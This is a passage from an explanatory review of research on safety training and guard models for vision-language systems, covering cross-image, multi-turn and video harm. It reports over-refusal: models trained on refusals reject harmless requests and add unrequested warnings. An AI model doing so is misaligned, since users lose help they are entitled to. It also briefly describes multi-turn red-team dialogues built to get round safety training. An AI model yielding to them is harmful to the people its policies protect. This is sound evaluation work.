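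Instructions alone were much less effective than training. When Ding and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to think step by step, the rate of unsafe answers to hard requests rose from 89.4% to 95.5%. Telling it to first assess the safety of the request lowered the rate only to 69.2%.

#### Why the remaining gap is hard to interpret

Two-image training reduced unsafe answers to below 2%, 11 to 26 points lower than single-image training. The number of images is only one possible reason, because the two-image training set also had twice as many unsafe examples and came from the same process as the test. The training set and the test both contain requests that refer to "the first image" and "the second image", and most of their pictures come from the same generator.

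The style of the pictures cannot explain the whole gap, because a gap remained when the test used real photographs: 12–18% of answers were unsafe after single-image training, compared with 1–2% after two-image training. But the real photographs came with the same requests, so the assistants could still have learned to treat any request to combine two pictures in this way as dangerous. Ding and colleagues also removed two categories, privacy and self-harm, from the training data and report that the assistant still generalised well to both, but the requests in those categories follow the same pattern too.

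Every request in the MIS test is unsafe, so an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. A high score can therefore reflect excessive caution rather than good judgement. When Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B on MIRage answers rewritten to begin with "I'm sorry", it gave no unsafe answers on any part of the test. But on the safe scenes in MSSBench, which pairs each request with a safe and an unsafe scene, it answered correctly in only 43.7% of cases, compared with 87.7% after normal MIRage training.

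Results on the unsafe scenes in MSSBench are another reason for doubt. After MIRage training, InternVL2.5-8B responded correctly to only 40.0% of them, and the other three assistants to between 15% and 33%. Each scene has just one picture, so the assistants should have done much better if the training had given them a general ability to connect pictures with requests. The near-perfect MIS scores probably depend partly on the familiar form of the requests.

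Another experiment shows that pictures in the training data do matter. Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B on the original harmful questions from MIS as text that named the objects. The share of unsafe answers to hard requests fell from 84.5% to 40.4%, whereas MIRage lowered it to 0.2%. They did not try a single-image version of the questions, for example with one object pictured and the other named in the text, which would have shown how much the second image adds.

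### Effects on general ability and harmless requests

Safety training on single images can also make a model too cautious with several images. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard with its original short refusals and then gave it ordinary questions about images. Its accuracy fell by 7 points on a single-image test, 9 points on a mixed test and 17 points on a multi-image test. Most of the failed answers they examined began with "I'm sorry". InternVL2.5-8B showed the same pattern, but it lost only 1 to 2 points.

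The model seems to have learned to associate refusal with the presence of a picture. When Ding and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B harmless requests as text, it refused 18% of them. When they added a plain white picture, it refused 42%. Such a model would appear safer on a test of harmful multi-image requests, but only because it refuses more of everything. The rewritten VLGuard answers reduced the loss on the multi-image test from 17 points to about 1.

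MIRage raised average accuracy on five tests of general image understanding by 0.4 to 0.8 points for all four assistants. For InternVL2.5-8B, the average rose from 60.5% to 61.3%, while single-image training lowered it to 58.5%. Ding and colleagues attribute the advantage to better visual reasoning from multi-image training.

The 500 general questions explain much of the difference between MIRage and single-image training. Without them, MIRage left InternVL2.5-8B's average at 60.5%, the same as before training. Adding the same 500 questions to single-image training brought its average to 60.1%, which narrows the difference between the two methods from 2.8 points to 1.2.

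MIRage made InternVL2.5-8B more cautious with harmless requests. Its accuracy on the safe scenes in MSSBench fell from 99.7% to 87.7%, about the same as after single-image training. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to the benchmark's scoring, which counts a helpful answer as wrong if it includes a warning. In their example, the user asks how to improve a tennis grip and attaches a picture of a young child with a racket. The assistant gives useful advice but also recommends protective gear. Adding such a warning is a minor fault in an assistant, but a guard that judged the request unsafe would block it.

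Training with MIRage raised the oversensitivity score on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests that can look risky, from 5.7 to 20.3. Training on VLGuard raised it to 87.3. These tests mostly measure caution with one picture, and Ding and colleagues did not build a matching set of harmless requests for the two-image test.

### From several images back to one

Two-image training also improved assistants' safety with single images. On three conventional safety tests, including MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV, InternVL2.5-8B gave about as few unsafe answers after MIRage training as after single-image training. The table shows the percentage of safe answers that Ding and colleagues reported on SIUO, a harder benchmark in which the picture and the request are each harmless alone but risky together.

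| Assistant | Original model | Single-image training | Two-image training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 24.9 | 64.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2 | 40.5 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 26.3 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 18.0 | 49.7 | 38.3 |

For three assistants, two-image training worked better on SIUO than direct training on one image with text, but for MiniCPM-V 2.6 it was clearly worse. SIUO has only 167 cases, so the difference of at most two points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B amounts to two answers, and the 11-point loss for MiniCPM-V 2.6 amounts to 19. Training on two images can evidently teach an assistant to combine one image with text, but not reliably better than direct training does.

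The evidence on guards comes from MiShield, which Lv and colleagues trained only on image sets and then tested on two collections of single images. It correctly classified 77.9% of the images in UnsafeBench and 83.3% of those in the LlavaGuard test set.

| Model | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard test |
|---|---:|---:|
| InternVL3-8B | 66.4% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 82.5% |
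| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 83.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| MiShield-8B | 77.9% | 83.3% |

MiShield is clearly usable on single images, with the highest accuracy on UnsafeBench and the second-highest on the LlavaGuard test. Lv and colleagues infer that the multi-image training did little harm to its single-image ability. But the table omits Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they built MiShield from. The training helped considerably if that model scored 70% on UnsafeBench, left accuracy unchanged if it scored 78%, and did damage if it scored 85%.

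Accuracy also doesn't show how many of a guard's errors are missed unsafe images and how many are false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, 78% accuracy could mean a recall of 90% with a false positive rate of 34%, or a recall of 66% with a false positive rate of 10%. Lv and colleagues publish only accuracy for these two collections, so an operator cannot tell which case MiShield is closer to.

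Lv and colleagues kept some kinds of harm out of the training data and tested MiShield on sets of images from those categories. Its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 63.5% for the original model, Qwen3-VL-8B. This 23-point gain is about as large as the 20-point gain on familiar categories, so MiShield apparently learned more than a list of specific harmful combinations.

One reason for caution is that MiShield could have relied on the source or style of the pictures, as in the main test. Another is that Lv and colleagues report identical results for Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on all three measures in this test, although the two models differ on the main test. One row may be a copying error, in which case the real gain could be larger or smaller.

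### An experiment that would isolate the effect

SafeAtlas Guard-8B and MiShield-8B both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, but Wang and colleagues trained SafeAtlas Guard on about 1.5 million single-image examples, while Lv and colleagues trained MiShield on 2,294 image sets. Testing SafeAtlas Guard on the MIIT sets is already possible and would be a quick first check of whether extensive single-image training helps at all with cross-image harm. A good score would be strong evidence that it does, but a poor score would be harder to interpret because the two guards also learned different policies from differently labelled data.

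To isolate the effect of multi-image training, researchers would need to fine-tune one base model in several ways, with the same number of examples, the same policy and the same training settings. At least three versions would be useful:

- a guard trained only on examples with one image;
- a guard trained on the same examples, but with harmless pictures added to half of them;
- a guard for which half of the examples are image sets that are safe or unsafe only because of how the pictures combine.

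The untuned model should also be run on every test, because MiShield's single-image results are hard to interpret without it. Image sets contain more pictures than single-image examples, so a gain could come simply from training on more pictures. An additional single-image guard, trained on as many pictures as the other two, would show whether it does.

The tests should vary the number of images and the type of harm separately. For harm visible in one picture, researchers could present that picture alone and then hide it among 1, 2, 4, 9 and 19 harmless ones, in different positions. For harm that appears only when pictures are combined, they could start with the fewest pictures that convey it and add irrelevant ones. Each unsafe set would need a closely matched safe set from the same source. All guards should receive the same accompanying text, or none, so that what they are judging does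 not change with the number of images.

Recall would have to be compared at the same false positive rate on whole sets of images, because a guard could otherwise appear to improve just by flagging more. If the single-image guard kept its recall as harmless images were added, its training would carry over to larger inputs. If it still missed cross-image harm and only the guard trained on combinations caught it, developers would need training examples of that harm, not just more images per example. If the guard trained with added harmless images also improved on cross-image harm, training on several images would help even without examples of that harm.

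Small tests could easily miss such differences. With 287 unsafe sets, as in the MIIT test, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The experiment would need at least 287 unsafe sets for every combination of image count and type of harm.

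## Images spread over a conversation or a video

A user might send the photograph of heroin and ask "What is this?", then ask "How do I buy it?" three messages later without attaching anything. A guard that receives only the latest message cannot tell that "it" means heroin, so it needs the earlier image and the messages in between. The first question is weak evidence of intent, because a worried parent might ask it too. If the assistant refuses to help with the purchase, the user has broken the policy but the assistant has not, so an operator needs a separate verdict on each.

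### Building and labelling the MMDS dialogues

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe LLaVAShield, a guard for conversations with several images, in a paper of the same name. They trained it on their own dataset, Multimodal Multi-turn Dialogue Safety (MMDS), which covers eight broad categories of harm and 60 subcategories.

The unsafe dialogues started from 348 harmful goals, most of them written by a language model. A vision-language model then played a user pursuing each goal with text and images, GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered as the assistant, and GPT-4o scored the answers for harm. After filtering, 756 dialogues remained, averaging about four turns. The 2,000 safe dialogues came from MMDU-45k, an existing collection of conversations about several images.

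Three professional safety analysts reviewed each unsafe dialogue, and their majority vote decided the labels for the user and the assistant. Every simulated user had a harmful goal, so Huang and colleagues labelled all of them unsafe. The analysts' votes therefore mattered mainly for the assistant's label and the category of harm.

Huang and colleagues also made 1,728 altered copies, which brought the total to 4,484. In some, GPT-5-mini rewrote harmful answers as safe ones, so that the guard would learn to label an assistant safe when it responds well to a harmful user. Others contain only one side of the conversation. Some have a shortened policy, and the dialogue's label changes from "unsafe" to "safe" only if the missing rules are the ones it broke.

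### What LLaVAShield takes in and puts out

LLaVAShield is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-OV-7B, a general vision-language model. It takes as input instructions, the rules in force and the whole conversation, with the images numbered in order so that it can track them across turns. It outputs a verdict, a category and an explanation for the user's side of the conversation, and the same three for the assistant's. The verdicts come before the explanations, and a version trained without explanations scored within two F1 points of the original on both sides.

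In one test, Huang and colleagues removed only policy rules that the dialogue had not broken, which should leave the verdict unchanged. LLaVAShield was right in 84% of cases, compared with 94% for a version trained without any altered copies. A version trained on all the altered copies except those with irrelevant rules removed was right in 2%. It had apparently learned from the other shortened policies that a short policy means "safe", and LLaVAShield seems to have kept some of this shortcut.

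That makes another result less impressive. In a test on 50 dialogues, with the rules they had broken removed from the policy, LLaVAShield correctly flagged none of the users or assistants, while GPT-5-mini still flagged 30% of the users and 34% of the assistants.

### Results on 330 dialogues

In the MMDS test set, the user is unsafe in 170 dialogues and the assistant in 129, so in 41 dialogues the assistant stayed safe although the user did not. All other figures are percentages.

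| System | User: recall | User: precision | User: F1 | Assistant: recall | Assistant: precision | Assistant: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.6 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 11.8 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 40.3 | 94.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 98.7 | 61.5 | 41.1 | 98.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1 | 100.0 | 64.0 | 48.8 | 100.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 64.3 | 98.8 | 77.9 |
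| OpenAI's moderation service | – | – | – | 23.3 | 79.0 | 35.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.7 | 100.0 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 81.5 | 28.2 |
| LLaVAShield | 91.8 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 92.2 |

LLaVAShield caught 156 of the 170 unsafe users, while the model it came from caught one. LLaVAShield wrongly flagged none of the 160 safe users and three of the 201 safe assistants.

The two existing moderation tools were at a disadvantage. OpenAI's service accepts one image per call, so Huang and colleagues used it only on the assistants' answers, which they submitted as text. Llama Guard 4 judges only the last message in a conversation, but the labels cover everything the user or assistant wrote, so it can miss a violation in an earlier message.

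A separate comparison, on the 129 dialogues in which both sides were unsafe, suggests that this matters. Llama Guard 4 judged single turns and caught 33 of the 129 unsafe users. In the main test, where it received the whole conversation, it caught only 13 of all 170. LlavaGuard, which received only images, caught 14.7% of the 129, and Qwen3Guard, which received only text, caught 15.5%. Overall, 38.8% were caught by at least one of the three guards, while LLaVAShield caught 89.9%.

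Huang and colleagues conclude that many risks appear only when a guard processes images and text across turns. That is plausible, but LLaVAShield was also the only one of these guards trained on such dialogues. Running LLaVAShield on isolated turns would show how much the context adds.

#### False alarms in ordinary conversations

Almost every system in the table had a precision near 100% for users, which suggests that the safe dialogues were easy to recognise. They came from a different source than the unsafe ones, so a guard could also learn to tell the two apart by style.

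LLaVAShield did much worse on ordinary conversations. Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs. It flagged 15.1% of the users and 13.0% of the assistants, compared with 3.8% and 8.3% for GPT-5-mini. If 1% of users were harmful and recall stayed the same as on MMDS, about 6% of LLaVAShield's flags on users would be correct, compared with about 14% for GPT-5-mini. LLaVAShield also raised many false alarms on single images in the *SingGuard* tests.

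LLaVAShield's recall seems to depend less on the style of the simulated attacks. Two experts wrote 16 unsafe dialogues without following set patterns, and the model flagged the user in 15 of them.

### Whether recall changes with the number of turns

Each MMDS label applies to a whole dialogue. LLaVAShield reads the whole dialogue, including the assistant's last answer, before judging the user. A guard that filters requests has to decide before that answer exists, so the test does not show whether LLaVAShield would have flagged the user in time to prevent harm.

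Huang and colleagues do not report the guard's recall by number of turns either. They measured how harmful the assistants' answers were at each turn of the unsafe dialogues. The average score rose over the first six turns and then fluctuated, but few dialogues lasted that long.

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) also studied assistants. They turned 2,000 harmful requests, each with one image, into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. All 17 assistants gave more unsafe answers after eight turns than to the single request. GPT-4o's share of unsafe answers rose from 15.4% for a single request to 35.8% with two turns and 50.8% with eight.

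Length is not the only possible cause, because the dialogues also used techniques for getting around safety training, and Zhu and colleagues edited out earlier refusals. An assistant may keep cooperating because the conversation shows it cooperating earlier. Each dialogue had only one image, so the study does not show what happens as images accumulate.

A direct test for guards would be to cut each dialogue after every turn, label each shortened version separately, and report recall and false positives at each length, but neither study does this.

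### How GuardReasoner-Omni samples a video

A video is a long, ordered set of images. A two-minute video at 30 frames a second contains 3,600 frames, so guards usually process only a sample.

GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on video sampled at one frame a second, up to 128 frames. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports that each frame had at most about 50,000 pixels, compared with up to 1.6 million for a still image. At that size, 128 frames still contain about four times as many pixels as the largest still image.

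The table gives F1 in percent on five video tests for the 7-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-Omni, its predecessor GuardReasoner-VL-7B, and Llama Guard 4. The third column shows whether GuardReasoner-Omni's training data included examples from the same dataset as the test.

| Test | Input | Dataset used in training | GuardReasoner-Omni | GuardReasoner-VL | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
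| UCF-Crime | video | yes | 89.9 | 76.1 | 8.2 |
| XD-Violence | video | yes | 95.9 | 86.3 | 19.0 |
| FVC | video | no | 69.1 | 62.7 | 28.4 |
| SafeSora | video and text | yes | 57.9 | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| VA-SafetyBench | video and text | no | 91.4 | 79.5 | 77.0 |

GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 81.2% on video and 92.4% on images. These averages give larger tests more weight, and nearly half of the image examples come from SPA-VL, a dataset also used in training, on which the guard scored 99.6%. On the tests that *GuardReasoner-Omni* lists as having no text, the same weighting gives 89.1% for video and 78.2% for images, so the overall averages do not show that video is harder.

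The guard did worst on SafeSora even though SafeSora was part of its training, so familiarity with the data does not explain all the differences between video tests. It correctly classified only 57% of the videos in FVC, which contains debunked and verified videos. A video's frames often do not show the facts needed to judge whether it is misleading.

### What training on mixed media adds

GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. Its developers did not train a version that left out any of these media, so how much the mixture contributed is unknown. On the three image-only tests, it scored within six points of GuardReasoner-VL-7B, ahead on two and behind on one, so adding video and audio did not obviously harm its handling of images.

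GuardReasoner-VL is a useful comparison because it was trained only on text and images. The testers gave it 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and counted the video as harmful if it flagged any of them. Under this rule, each frame adds another chance of a false alarm, as each image does when a guard checks the images in a post separately.

Even so, GuardReasoner-VL-7B had an F1 of 86.3% on XD-Violence. On VA-SafetyBench, the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL scored 85.6%, slightly above the 84.5% of GuardReasoner-Omni at the same size. Training on still images can evidently carry over to video when a single frame or the accompanying text reveals the harm. Llama Guard 4, tested in the same way, did badly on both videos and images without text.

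### What sampling can miss

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that checking sampled frames separately can miss harm in the frames between them and harm that depends on their order.

The risk of missing a short scene depends on the gap between samples. With 16 evenly spaced frames, a ten-minute video has one sample every 37.5 seconds, so a five-second scene has about a 13% chance of being sampled. With 128 frames, the gap is 4.7 seconds, so at least one frame falls within the scene, though that frame may be blurred or miss the decisive moment.

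Giving a model more frames does not always improve its accuracy. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on harmful videos, using 2 to 64 frames per video. Accuracy rose sharply up to eight frames, but changed by at most 1.7% from 8 to 64. The study concludes that the models had the visual information they needed but failed to combine it, which is also the difficulty with cross-image harm.

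By contrast, *HAS* (2026), a paper on general video understanding, reports that sampling more frames per second usually improved accuracy because the model was less likely to miss key moments. Both findings can hold if harm in the first study was spread over the video, so that a few frames were enough to show its parts. A brief violent act in a long recording would need denser sampling.

In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, accuracy rose with video resolution until it levelled off at 480p, which is about 400,000 pixels per frame. GuardReasoner-Omni's training frames had at most an eighth as many pixels, so they may have lost useful detail.

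Another approach is to sample the same video at several frame rates. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of potentially harmful short videos of teenagers, counted a video as harmful if the model flagged it at any of the rates, which gave a recall of up to 96.6%. This rule also adds false alarms and requires several runs per video. The result does not show how recall changes as frames are added to a single input. *Distributed Implicit Harm* comes closer to measuring that, but it reports accuracy instead of recall and tests general-purpose models instead of guards.

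### The cost of longer inputs

In a conversation with one new image per turn, a guard that rereads everything after each turn processes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 images over *n* turns. For ten turns, that is 55 images instead of 10. Storing the model's intermediate results avoids most of the repeated work, but it takes memory, and attention must still relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that long dialogues need more computation but give no timings.

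For video, *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by reserving slow reasoning for doubtful cases. A small classifier first uses the internal vectors of a vision-language model to sort the video into one of six harm categories or "safe". If the classifier's confidence is below 90%, the system describes each frame in words and has the model reason before giving a verdict.

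| Version of SafeLens | Average time per video | Average accuracy over seven categories | Safe videos labelled safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast check only | 0.04 s | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| Slow reasoning only | 5.02 s | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Slow reasoning when unsure | 1.76 s | 76.7% | 79.5% |

The combined system matched the accuracy of slow reasoning in about a third of the time. However, it labelled 20.5% of safe videos as harmful, compared with 12.4% for the fast check alone. On a platform where most videos are harmless, an operator might therefore prefer the fast check alone, even with unlimited computing power.

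Nahin and colleagues measured these times on clips that average about six seconds. SafeLens samples at most one frame a second, so it typically processed about six frames per clip. A ten-minute video could take far longer.
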